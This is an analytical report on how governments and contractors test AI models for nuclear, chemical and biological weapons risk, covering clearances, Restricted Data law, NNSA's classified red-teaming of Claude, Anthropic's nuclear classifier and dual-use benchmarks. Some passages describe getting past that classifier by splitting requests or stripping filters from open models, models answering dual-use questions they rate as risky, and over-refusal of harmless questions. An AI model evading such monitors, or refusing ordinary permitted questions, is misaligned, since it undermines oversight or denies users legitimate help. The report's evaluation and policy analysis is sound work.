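About 80% of workers start work after a preliminary decision based on quick checks, while the full investigation continues, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A new chemist could write unclassified questions in the meantime, though classified work would normally have to wait.

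Laboratory scientists often already have the right clearance. According to NISPPAC's monthly counts, DOE contractors received 9,265 first-time decisions at the Top Secret level in 2025 and 2,093 at the Secret level, so Q, DOE's Top Secret-level clearance, is the usual one for their new applicants. Before a laboratory physicist and a Commerce Department engineer can discuss a weapons question, the engineer will usually need more paperwork.

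### The British clearances

Britain's two main clearance levels for this work are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). For SC, officials check criminal, credit and security service records. SC allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. For DV, an investigating officer also interviews the applicant at length about their private life and finances, and questions referees. DV allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material.

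In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a researcher on biological models, who must pass a Security Check (SC) to be appointed and then undergo Developed Vetting (DV). The institute will sponsor applicants who have neither clearance, but it expects them to have lived in Britain for about five years for SC and around ten for DV. These residency requirements would exclude many foreign scientists who have the skills. The advertisement doesn't include how long either check takes.

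### Secret from the moment of creation

Most secrets start out as unclassified information until an official decides to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reverses this for nuclear weapons. It defines Restricted Data as all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

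The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, which includes a good deal of basic weapons physics and most of what engineers need to know about power reactors. Everything else in these categories is secret from its creation, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of a Princeton undergraduate who makes a discovery independently. DOE applied the rule in 2001, when it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

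Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

No comparable statute covers chemistry or biology. Information in those fields becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, and ordinarily only if the government owns or controls it. A company's chatbot can therefore give an alarming answer about a pathogen without creating classified information. This may be one reason Commerce leads the unclassified tests in chemistry and biology, while DOE leads even the unclassified nuclear tests.

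### When a model works it out from public sources

It is unclear how the law applies to a model that assembles weapons information from public sources. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the article together from interviews with scientists and DOE employees. The government accepted that the science was public but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A judge, with some misgivings, temporarily blocked publication.

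Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that gives bomb-making instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public material. The precedent is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The government dropped the case later in 1979, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

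The criminal offence requires intent to injure or reason to expect injury. In The Progressive's case, the judge appeared to infer this from the danger of the information itself. Zhang and Henderson argue that, by this reasoning, a developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect harm. A developer that tests its models carefully and records the results could also create evidence against itself that a developer that never tests would not. A developer might therefore want written assurance from the government before it invites nuclear specialists to examine a model.

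It is also hard to decide what would be secret. If a developer runs a model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter is Restricted Data. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might be "born secret". Taken literally, this would mean that every engineer who handles the weights needs a Q clearance, and that thousands of people who downloaded them hold classified information. Officials would probably be reluctant to say so, since they could not recover the copies.

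Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and explain to developers how to test for this problem. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will soon build comparable models. They also doubt that controlling information is the right long-term approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and by their account the government classified his work. If a model could do the same for anyone who asked, governments might do better to focus on later obstacles, such as access to plutonium and enriched uranium.

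A government engineer without a clearance who questions a model about nuclear weapons may receive an answer that is Restricted Data, and he won't know enough to recognise it. He also can't email the answer to a laboratory physicist to check whether it is right. If it is classified, the email breaks the rules, and DOE's "no comment" policy forbids people with clearances to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public. Even telling him the answer is wrong would reveal information. Engineers without clearances therefore have good reason to leave detailed nuclear questions to the laboratories.

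### Need to know, buildings and citizenship

Seeing classified information takes both a clearance and a need to know, meaning that the person's current work requires the information. A CAISI chemist with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no automatic right to see nuclear test results. This rule limits the damage that one disloyal or careless person can do. But it can also make AI testing harder, because the person who would notice that a model has the same weakness in two fields may not have a need to know about both.

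People doing classified work also need an approved room and an approved computer. Contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months, largely because of a backlog at one accrediting organisation. Computer approvals are faster, and the Pentagon's security agency took 64 days on average to approve contractors' classified systems. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's shared system without building their own facilities. This could help a university laboratory contribute to classified tests if it gets approval as an institution, though contractors complained that officials judge universities as if they were companies. National laboratories already have approved rooms and systems.

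Only US citizens can get American security clearances, with narrow exceptions. CAISI goes further and employs only citizens, even for unclassified work, according to NIST. The rule probably matters most in biology, because many young researchers in American laboratories come from abroad. A foreign virologist could still help as an outside expert or through a contractor, but could not join the staff who design the tests.

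Britain's AI Security Institute says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, and it relies on the residence rules to screen them. It asks candidates on its application form whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries that share intelligence most closely.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

A collection of facts can be classified even if each fact is public, because the selection reveals something new. The government made this argument against The Progressive, and it applies to AI tests too.

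Even if a weapons scientist wrote 100 questions that an expert could answer from textbooks, the set would show which topics she thought worth asking about and, by omission, which she considered trivial. A list of the questions that several models failed would be more sensitive, since it would show what is hard to find in public sources. A record of her conversation with a model could be as revealing, because each follow-up question shows which part of the previous answer interested her.

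Someone with a clearance therefore has to review the question set as a whole, because checking each question separately can't make the set safe. The set needs another review whenever anyone adds scores or answers. These reviews take time from the few specialists who also write the questions.

### From the laboratory to the developer

The physicist described earlier works on a classified computer, where she records her question, the model's answer and why she thinks the answer matters. Colleagues with a Q clearance and a need to know can read this record and check her judgement. At this stage, the only loss is that the developer can't watch.

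The physicist then has to tell the Commerce engineer what she found. If he has no clearance, he can't receive the classified briefings provided for in the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) 2024 memorandum. A DOE classification reviewer can approve an unclassified summary for him, for example that the model gives significant help in one area of nuclear weapons work and that its safeguards failed. He then knows roughly how serious the laboratory thinks the problem is, but not which answer caused concern, so he can't judge whether the physicist was too strict or too lenient, or compare her finding with his own tests.

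A cleared engineer would do better, but perhaps only slightly, because the provision covers "classified outcomes and conclusions", which may not include the questions or the model's answers. The memorandum also says DOE will share red-teaming techniques and outcomes "as appropriate". That wording could cover transcripts, but DOE decides whether to share them.

Someone must then tell the developer. The Commerce Department is the obvious choice, but the memorandum also allows government staff to contact industry directly, with lawyers negotiating any agreement needed to protect the information. The developer's engineers, if they lack clearances, get the unclassified summary or something vaguer, so they can't reproduce the conversation and have to guess what to fix.

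Suppose that, in the chocolate test, the temperature at which good crystals form were a state secret. The chocolatier could tell the developer that the model helps too much with tempering, but not which sentence in its answer revealed the secret. The developer's engineers might then make the model refuse every question about melting chocolate, which would annoy thousands of home cooks, and the model might still reveal the temperature in an answer about cocoa butter.

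One remedy is for the engineers to change the model and send it back to the physicist, who reports whether the problem remains. This tells them reliably whether the change worked without revealing the secret, but each attempt takes more of the laboratory's time, and they have little idea why an attempt failed. A developer can also employ a few people with clearances, who can read the finding and steer their colleagues towards the right area but can't copy the details into the company's unclassified training system.

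Some useful information from classified testing does reach AI developers. NNSA tested a Claude model in a top secret environment in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The collaboration later led Anthropic to work on a tool that detects troubling conversations about nuclear weapons, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Such a tool needs to recognise the topic of a conversation, and officials can describe a topic without revealing secrets more easily than they can describe a specific flaw.

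### Whether to test at the classified level

The best argument for classified testing is that a specialist can ask exactly what she wants to know and compare the answer with the truth only in a classified setting. On an unclassified system, she has to avoid the most important questions and can't write down why an answer is wrong.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, questions how much secret information testers could find in a model. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter for nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to any. This is a strong argument against the idea that a chatbot might recite a secret document, but a weaker one when a model combines public facts, as Morland did, or has learned from secrets that had already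 leaked onto the internet. Only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether a model has arrived at them, so even a sceptic has reason to want the test done once.

Classification also protects the test questions. If they leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and an attacker may learn what specialists consider important. Testers can keep unclassified questions private, as UK AISI does with some of its methods, but the questions would be stored on less secure computers and a breach would carry lighter penalties.

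One argument for keeping testing unclassified is that it makes recruitment easier. If the work needs no clearance, a tester can hire a biologist from a university or a company in weeks, and can consult foreigners. Clearances are less of an obstacle for nuclear weapons testing, because the laboratories already have thousands of cleared scientists and almost everyone who applies for a clearance gets one. But experts in biology mostly work elsewhere, and would have little reason to spend months applying for access to secrets they don't need for their own work.

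Classification also limits what testers can share with foreign partners. Britain and the United States can exchange nuclear weapons information under their 1958 treaty, though testers would need their governments to agree that the treaty covers AI tests. The European AI Office has no such treaty, so it could receive conclusions but not the evidence behind them, and would have to rely on American officials' judgment when deciding whether to restrict a model. Governments can share unclassified tests in full, which lets them run the same questions and find out why their results differ.

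Openness also lets outside scientists catch mistakes in a test. In classified work, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have long checked each other's warhead designs, and they could do the same for AI tests. But the two laboratories share assumptions about what is difficult, and neither is likely to know much about how people use chatbots.

An unclassified test doesn't guarantee outside scrutiny either: the White House's halt to CAISI's publications in 2026 covered unclassified work too.

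## How nuclear specialists test a commercial model

In April 2024 NNSA's nuclear specialists began testing Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, on a Top Secret computer system. The results are secret, but Anthropic has published much more about one product of the testing, a program that searches users' chats for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Outsiders can therefore see in outline how a classified finding led to a change in a commercial service.

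### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

NNSA's specialists couldn't ask the public version of Claude classified questions, so Anthropic had to bring the model to them. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment.

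The specialists started with Claude 3 Sonnet. Two months later Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NNSA tested that too, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. NNSA had to test the new model because it might answer the same question quite differently, so tests of an old model quickly go out of date. Government purchasing is much slower than the release of new models. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said in June 2026 that the agency could no longer accept a procurement cycle of five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

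A Top Secret system isn't automatically approved for Restricted Data. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, also built with Amazon. A spokesperson told FedScoop that it was the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, presumably meaning approval across the whole agency. A narrower approval may therefore have covered the 2024 tests. Without that approval, the specialists would have had to keep design details out of their questions even on a Top Secret system, and the test would have been weaker than its classification suggests.

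Anthropic says in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that it relies on NNSA for all nuclear and radiological testing. NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The system card does report scores, thresholds and expert opinions for a long series of biology tests, but readers have to trust that NNSA's findings about nuclear weapons were acceptable.

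The system card dates the partnership from February 2024, while Anthropic's earlier accounts date it from April. The formal agreement may have come two months before the testing.

### How the findings became a filter

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard. Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA drew on the red-teaming to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff.

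Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. To test it, the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, according to FedScoop. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels and suggested improvements. They then repeated the process.

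In the chocolate example, where one temperature was a state secret, the chocolatier could still tell the company that a conversation deserves attention if the user describes dull chocolates and then asks for exact temperatures, and that questions about the price of cocoa are harmless. The company could build a filter from this advice, but the filter would detect what users were asking about, not whether the model's answers were correct.

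NNSA has to leave out any indicator that would itself reveal a secret, or make it vaguer, so the classifier may be weakest on the most sensitive topics. Anthropic staff without a clearance would have no way of noticing this.

Anthropic and NNSA also had to use invented prompts instead of real conversations, because Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy and NNSA wanted to protect its secrets. NNSA's specialists, who can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons, were therefore checking made-up examples, and most of the Anthropic staff who can see what users really ask lack the knowledge to judge the answers. If the classifier misses a subtle but dangerous conversation, neither group is likely to find out.

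### Where the 96% comes from

Anthropic reported that, in the test with synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The press mostly quoted the last figure, rounded to 96%. The classifier missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story.

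The three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 73%. If the figures come from the set of slightly more than 300 prompts, about 225 were harmful and only 80 to 90 were harmless, and the classifier missed about a dozen of the harmful ones.

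The 96% therefore depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. With 27% harmful prompts instead of 73%, the same classifier would have scored about 98.6%. In real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, a useless program that never flagged anything would score above 99.9%. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate predict the classifier's performance much better.

With about 225 harmful prompts, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97% because of chance alone. The choice of prompts is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and wrote the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so the prompts probably resemble what the classifier was looking for. A determined person would try to avoid those indicators, perhaps by splitting a project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic also refined the classifier between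 rounds of testing and doesn't make clear whether the final figures come from new prompts. If they come from prompts that guided the refinements, they are too optimistic.

Outside this test, Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is reassuring, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were, and testers trying to provoke a model are usually less subtle than someone trying to hide their intentions.

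### False alarms in a million harmless conversations

A test with no false alarms on 85 harmless prompts is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 85 prompts pass is (1 − *p*)⁸⁵. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time, and (1 − *p*)⁸⁵ equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of harmless prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

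Anthropic's result is therefore consistent with a classifier that never flags harmless conversations about nuclear topics, but also with a classifier that flags 1 in 29 of them. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 35,000 false alarms. Reviewing each for a minute would take an employee almost 15 weeks of full-time work.

The false-alarm rate matters so much because harmful conversations are rare. For illustration, the table uses an assumed rate of 100 harmful conversations for every million harmless ones about nuclear topics, and an assumed classifier that catches 95 of the 100.

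| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | Harmless test prompts needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 1 in 370 | 85 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About half | 30,000 |

The last column assumes that the test produces no false alarms. To be confident that half the flags were real, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts, roughly 350 times as many as it seems to have used. A company with a language model could easily generate that many. Checking the labels would be harder, though an ordinary physicist could probably confirm that most of the prompts were harmless and leave only the difficult cases to NNSA.

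The 3.5% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It also applies only to conversations like the harmless ones in the test. Most people ask a chatbot about recipes, homework or code, which should be much easier to classify as harmless. But real conversations about nuclear weapons are messier than invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events, so Anthropic knows the true rate isn't zero.

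Anthropic's remedy was to add a second stage of review. Its existing hierarchical summarisation system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified the chats about the Middle East as harmless. If a second stage removed 99% of the false alarms, even the worst case in the table would leave 350 for people to read. But a second stage can also dismiss dangerous conversations, and Anthropic's account doesn't include an error rate for the two stages combined. In August 2025 the company was running the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic.

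### Whether a chatbot adds anything to a solved problem

Some critics question whether anyone needs the classifier. Governments first built nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and much of the basic physics has been public for decades. Zhang and Henderson recount that John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a weapon on paper in 1976, described himself as an average or below-average physics student. The main obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard, international inspectors track and a chatbot can't supply. On this view, even a model that explained weapon design perfectly would make little difference, because design was not what stopped people.

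Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a model can't reveal secrets that were not in its training data supports the same conclusion. Together, the two arguments pose a dilemma for Anthropic, because a model that knows only public physics adds little, and a model probably doesn't know the important details if they are secret.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks because much useful knowledge falls between public physics and secret details. Phillips never built his design, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. A working weapon also depends on many engineering decisions that no single secret covers, and a model might help with these. That help would matter most to a group or government that already had the material, because guards and inspectors would no longer be an obstacle.

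That reply also exposes a weakness in the classifier. A government's weapons engineers would ask many ordinary manufacturing questions, which a filter that looks for signs of weapons work would probably let through. They could also download an open model and run it without a filter. The classifier is better suited to catching amateurs, who are more likely to ask about weapons directly but are also the least likely to get hold of the material.

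Some nuclear threats don't require a bomb, so the argument that bomb design is a solved problem has little bearing on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is also concerned about attacks on places that process radiological or nuclear materials, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. NNSA's red-teaming covered radiological risks as well as nuclear ones.

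Anthropic and NNSA have mostly defended the work as a precaution. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism, told Axios in 2024 that testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks was a "national security imperative". Anthropic argues that models are becoming more capable and that a private company can't assess nuclear risks by itself. Neither organization has published evidence from the tests that Claude gave dangerous help. Secrecy would prevent them from publishing a bad result in any detail, but it would also let them avoid admitting that the specialists found nothing.

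The precautionary argument is fairly persuasive for the testing, which takes some specialists' time and could settle whether a model knows more than critics expect. It is less persuasive for the classifier, which also affects users. If a nuclear engineering student's chats trigger a false alarm, an employee may read them, or the student could lose access to legitimate help if Anthropic blocked flagged conversations. The public evidence doesn't show how often this happens.

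### Other developers and NNSA

Anthropic presented its classifier as a blueprint for the industry and planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build something similar with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could do so easily. Each company would still need NNSA to check the labels and suggest improvements, even if the software is easy to copy. The same few specialists would have to do this for every developer while continuing to test new models.

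The Frontier Model Forum has a working group on AI and nuclear risk, which aims to agree on threat scenarios, tests and safeguards. The Forum publishes the group's material only after experts in the field have reviewed it, because even a general paper might help an attacker. The group's web page lists one news item, Axios' story about Anthropic's classifier. The page has no information on whether NNSA has tested models from any of the Forum's other members.

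NNSA could have tested such models without a partnership like Anthropic's, because the Commerce Department can obtain models for the Energy Department under its own agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed these agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. A company's silence would be weak evidence of whether NNSA tested its model, since the company may not be free to disclose a classified test and may not know which agency's specialists questioned the model.

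### After the Pentagon's label

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that its technology would not control weapons without human involvement or support mass surveillance of Americans, while the department demanded unrestricted use for every lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). He gave them six months to phase it out.

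The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called unprecedented. The label bars the Defense Department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It doesn't directly apply to NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed on social media that it also barred companies doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some companies that run NNSA's laboratories also work for the military, and their lawyers may have advised caution.

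Trump's order was the more serious threat to the testing because it covered the Energy Department too. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is unclear from the statement what would happen to the red-teaming. The order applies most clearly to ordinary use, such as Lawrence Livermore's plan to give Claude to about 10,000 staff, described in Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. A specialist who tests a model for dangers doesn't rely on it for her work, but she still needs a copy on a government system, and an official who reads the order strictly could have that copy removed.

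The administration made at least one exception, for the NSA, which is unrelated to NNSA. In May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued deliveries of Anthropic's models to the NSA because the company's new model could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarised a New York Times report. A month later DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that some of the agency's staff had lost access to one of the company's models. NNSA could have sought an exception on the grounds that testing a model for nuclear risk protects the public whatever the government thinks of its maker, but there is no public sign that it did.

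Anthropic's later publications don't settle whether the testing stopped. The February 2026 system card, written before the order, describes the partnership with NNSA in the present tense. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, lists chemical and biological tests but has no nuclear heading. This is weak evidence that the testing stopped, because Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already released, so the company ran fewer tests on it. Anthropic had also reorganised its categories, and the June document defines its weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

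Anthropic runs the classifier on its own systems, so it doesn't need the government's permission to keep using it. Without NNSA, though, nobody could update the indicators with what specialists learn from newer models, and they would slowly become less useful. Losing the red-teaming would matter more, because Anthropic runs no nuclear tests itself. If NNSA has stopped testing, new versions of Claude may have reached the public without being examined by any nuclear weapons specialist.

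## Buying chemical and biological test questions from firms and academics

State testers have more choice of experts in chemistry and biology than in nuclear weapons, where NNSA's specialists work in the government's weapons programme and no company can sell what they know. Most chemical and biological experts work outside government, and many will write test questions for a fee. Since 2024, CAISSI, UK AISI and the European AI Office have all commissioned such work, partly from the same suppliers.

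### How specialists build a question set

The tester first has to decide what the test should cover. When NIST looked for contractors in autumn 2024, it listed eight kinds of chemical and biological ability it wanted to measure, from proposing promising research ideas to helping someone work out why an experiment had failed. It did not count experience of assessing AI for healthcare, factories or drug development, presumably because a company can have that experience without knowing anything about attackers.

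In a contract notice, UK AISI promises its supplier detailed guidance for each piece of work, so staff with clearances can choose the topics without explaining why each one matters. But a chemist who doesn't know a question's purpose can't point out that it covers a step nobody finds difficult.

A specialist then drafts each question with its official answer and, for free-text answers, a marking rubric. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but guessing inflates the scores. A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. By this formula, the scores of 64.6% to 76.5% that the four open models in Meta's comparison got on WMDP's chemistry questions correspond to knowing about 53% to 69% of the answers.

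Some developers score multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the probabilities that the language model Beam assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely letter as its answer. This is quick and needs no one to mark the answers. But a model that would refuse the question in conversation, or give a muddled explanation, can still get full marks.

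Next, other specialists check the draft, ideally by answering each question before they see the official answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each of WMDP's chemistry questions. The reviewers' independence matters as much as their number. Suppose 10% of the 408 questions were flawed in draft and each reviewer missed one flaw in five. Two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would leave about two flawed questions, but two with the same blind spots would leave about eight.

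The team also has people from outside the specialism try each question with ordinary web searches, and drops or rewrites the ones they get right. These searchers have to ignore the AI-written answers that search engines now often put above the results, because using them would spoil the comparison. This filter may select for obscure facts. A fact may be hard to find because nobody needs it, while the step that most people fail to carry out may be described in any textbook.

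Someone authorised to judge sensitive material then screens each question and the set as a whole. Question writers can avoid dangerous content by asking about a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a tender from UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, promises that all the institute's biological research will be based on peaceful applications. A stand-in is only useful if people fail at it for the same reasons they would fail at the real task, and it may take a defence scientist to confirm that.

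Specialists who did not write the questions then take the test to set the expert baseline. UK AISI's contract notice covers the questions, the rubrics, the expert baseline and the expert marking. Buying all of these from one supplier is convenient, but a supplier that misunderstands a topic may write a bad question about it, recruit experts who share the misunderstanding, and mark the model's answers on the same mistaken basis. A tester can reduce this risk by asking its own scientists, or a rival firm, to re-mark a sample of the answers.

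Finally, the tester has to keep the questions out of the models' training data. Private questions are safer than a public set like WMDP, but testing a closed model over the internet sends them to the developer's computers. The tester can check for leaks by occasionally writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether a model does suspiciously better on the old ones.

### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built with CAISSI. It was the first benchmark from their partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information handling, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them.

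Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse from the wording alone. DualChem uses realistic questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, a research lead at Scale who worked with CAISSI, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, because the same process can make a useful or a harmful material.

Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on the questions. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, chance could move a score of 67% by nearly 4 points either way. The gap between the best models and the average one is therefore too large to be due to chance, but a difference of two or three points between the top models could be.

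It is harder to judge whether 67% is worrying, because FedScoop's account has no score for human chemists. The best model could be well ahead of the specialists or well behind them. Scale aimed to study how much a novice gains from using a language model. The accuracy figures don't measure that, because they come from models working alone and include no comparison with a web search.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied most of the capacity to build the test. The two work under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, announced in February 2025. Under such an agreement, a federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to joint research with a company but, by law, can't pay the company. So CAISI got a test without buying it, and Scale got a public demonstration of a service it would like to sell. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations,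 told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government cared about.

Fenkell also argued that the government should analyse the results and decide policy itself. That division of labour is sensible, particularly since Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISSI's scientists helped to build DualChem, so they should be able to check the questions as well as the scores. Outside chemists will find that harder, because Scale withholds the data to keep models from training on it.

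### Why models answer questions they recognise as risky

The models' assessments of the seriousness of dual-use questions often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually still answered. Sehwag found this the most surprising result.

One likely explanation is that rating a question and replying to it are separate tasks. Rating a question's risk means classifying text, and the model's training data included a great deal about chemical hazards. When a user asks the question, the reply depends on how the developer trained the model to handle requests, probably with many openly harmful examples and fewer ambiguous ones. Nothing makes the model rate the question before replying, or act on the rating if it does.

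A high answer rate is also not a failure in itself. Most people who ask how to synthesise a protein are students or working scientists, and a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to them. Scale's stronger evidence is that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

The overall refusal rate hides this problem. A test might have 50 questions with high risk and little benefit, and 50 with low risk and high benefit. One model refuses 10 from each group, and another refuses 19 of the risky questions and one of the useful ones. Both refuse 20 out of 100, but only the second refuses risky questions more often than useful ones.

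*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a biology test designed to separate refusals caused by a prompt's risk from those caused by its topic. It has 47 groups of three prompts that describe the same kind of task at three levels of risk: benign, borderline and dual-use. Since only the risk changes within a group, a difference in refusals can't be due to the branch of biology. Another 15 prompts, which a model should refuse, show whether it refuses at all. The paper concludes that refusal rates misrank models.

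Refusals can also distort the accuracy figures. If Scale counted a refusal as a wrong answer, a cautious model would appear to know less than it does. Meta's team had a mild version of this problem on WMDP, where one of its four models refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions. When a developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards, CAISI can avoid the problem by measuring knowledge on that version and refusals on the public one. It could then count how many of the riskiest questions the public version answers correctly. That count would be more useful to an official than either the accuracy or the refusal rate.

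### The firms that CAISSI can call on

CAISSI also buys questions directly. On 14 August 2025 NIST awarded agreements for chemical and biological tests to five organisations, listed in NIST's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* (2025):

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research contractor in Ohio that also helps to run several of DOE's national laboratories
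- Deloitte Consulting, part of the accounting and consulting group
- Frontier Design Group, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia
- SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works on preventing engineered pandemics
- Signature Science, a contractor in Texas and a subsidiary of the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute

Signature Science announced its selection in October 2025. By its account, the centre will issue task orders, up to a ceiling of $3 million, to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological abilities and safety of advanced models. The work includes testing both general-purpose models and specialised chemical and biological ones before release. Signature Science (2025) offers laboratory studies of whether AI helps novices, and red-teaming by threat experts who test whether models will help someone harm people, livestock or crops. These experts also correct scientific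 errors in the models' answers and flag information that would be hard to find elsewhere. The announcement describes what the firm can do, but the centre may have ordered only some of it, or none.

All five hold basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders but don't oblige the government to place any. The $3 million is therefore a spending limit and doesn't show what any firm has earned. NIST calls it the "total agreement ceiling value" in a notice that covers all five, which suggests they share the limit. However, the contract database Federal Compass lists the same $3 million for SecureBio alone, under *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*. If each firm had its own ceiling, the total could reach $15 million.

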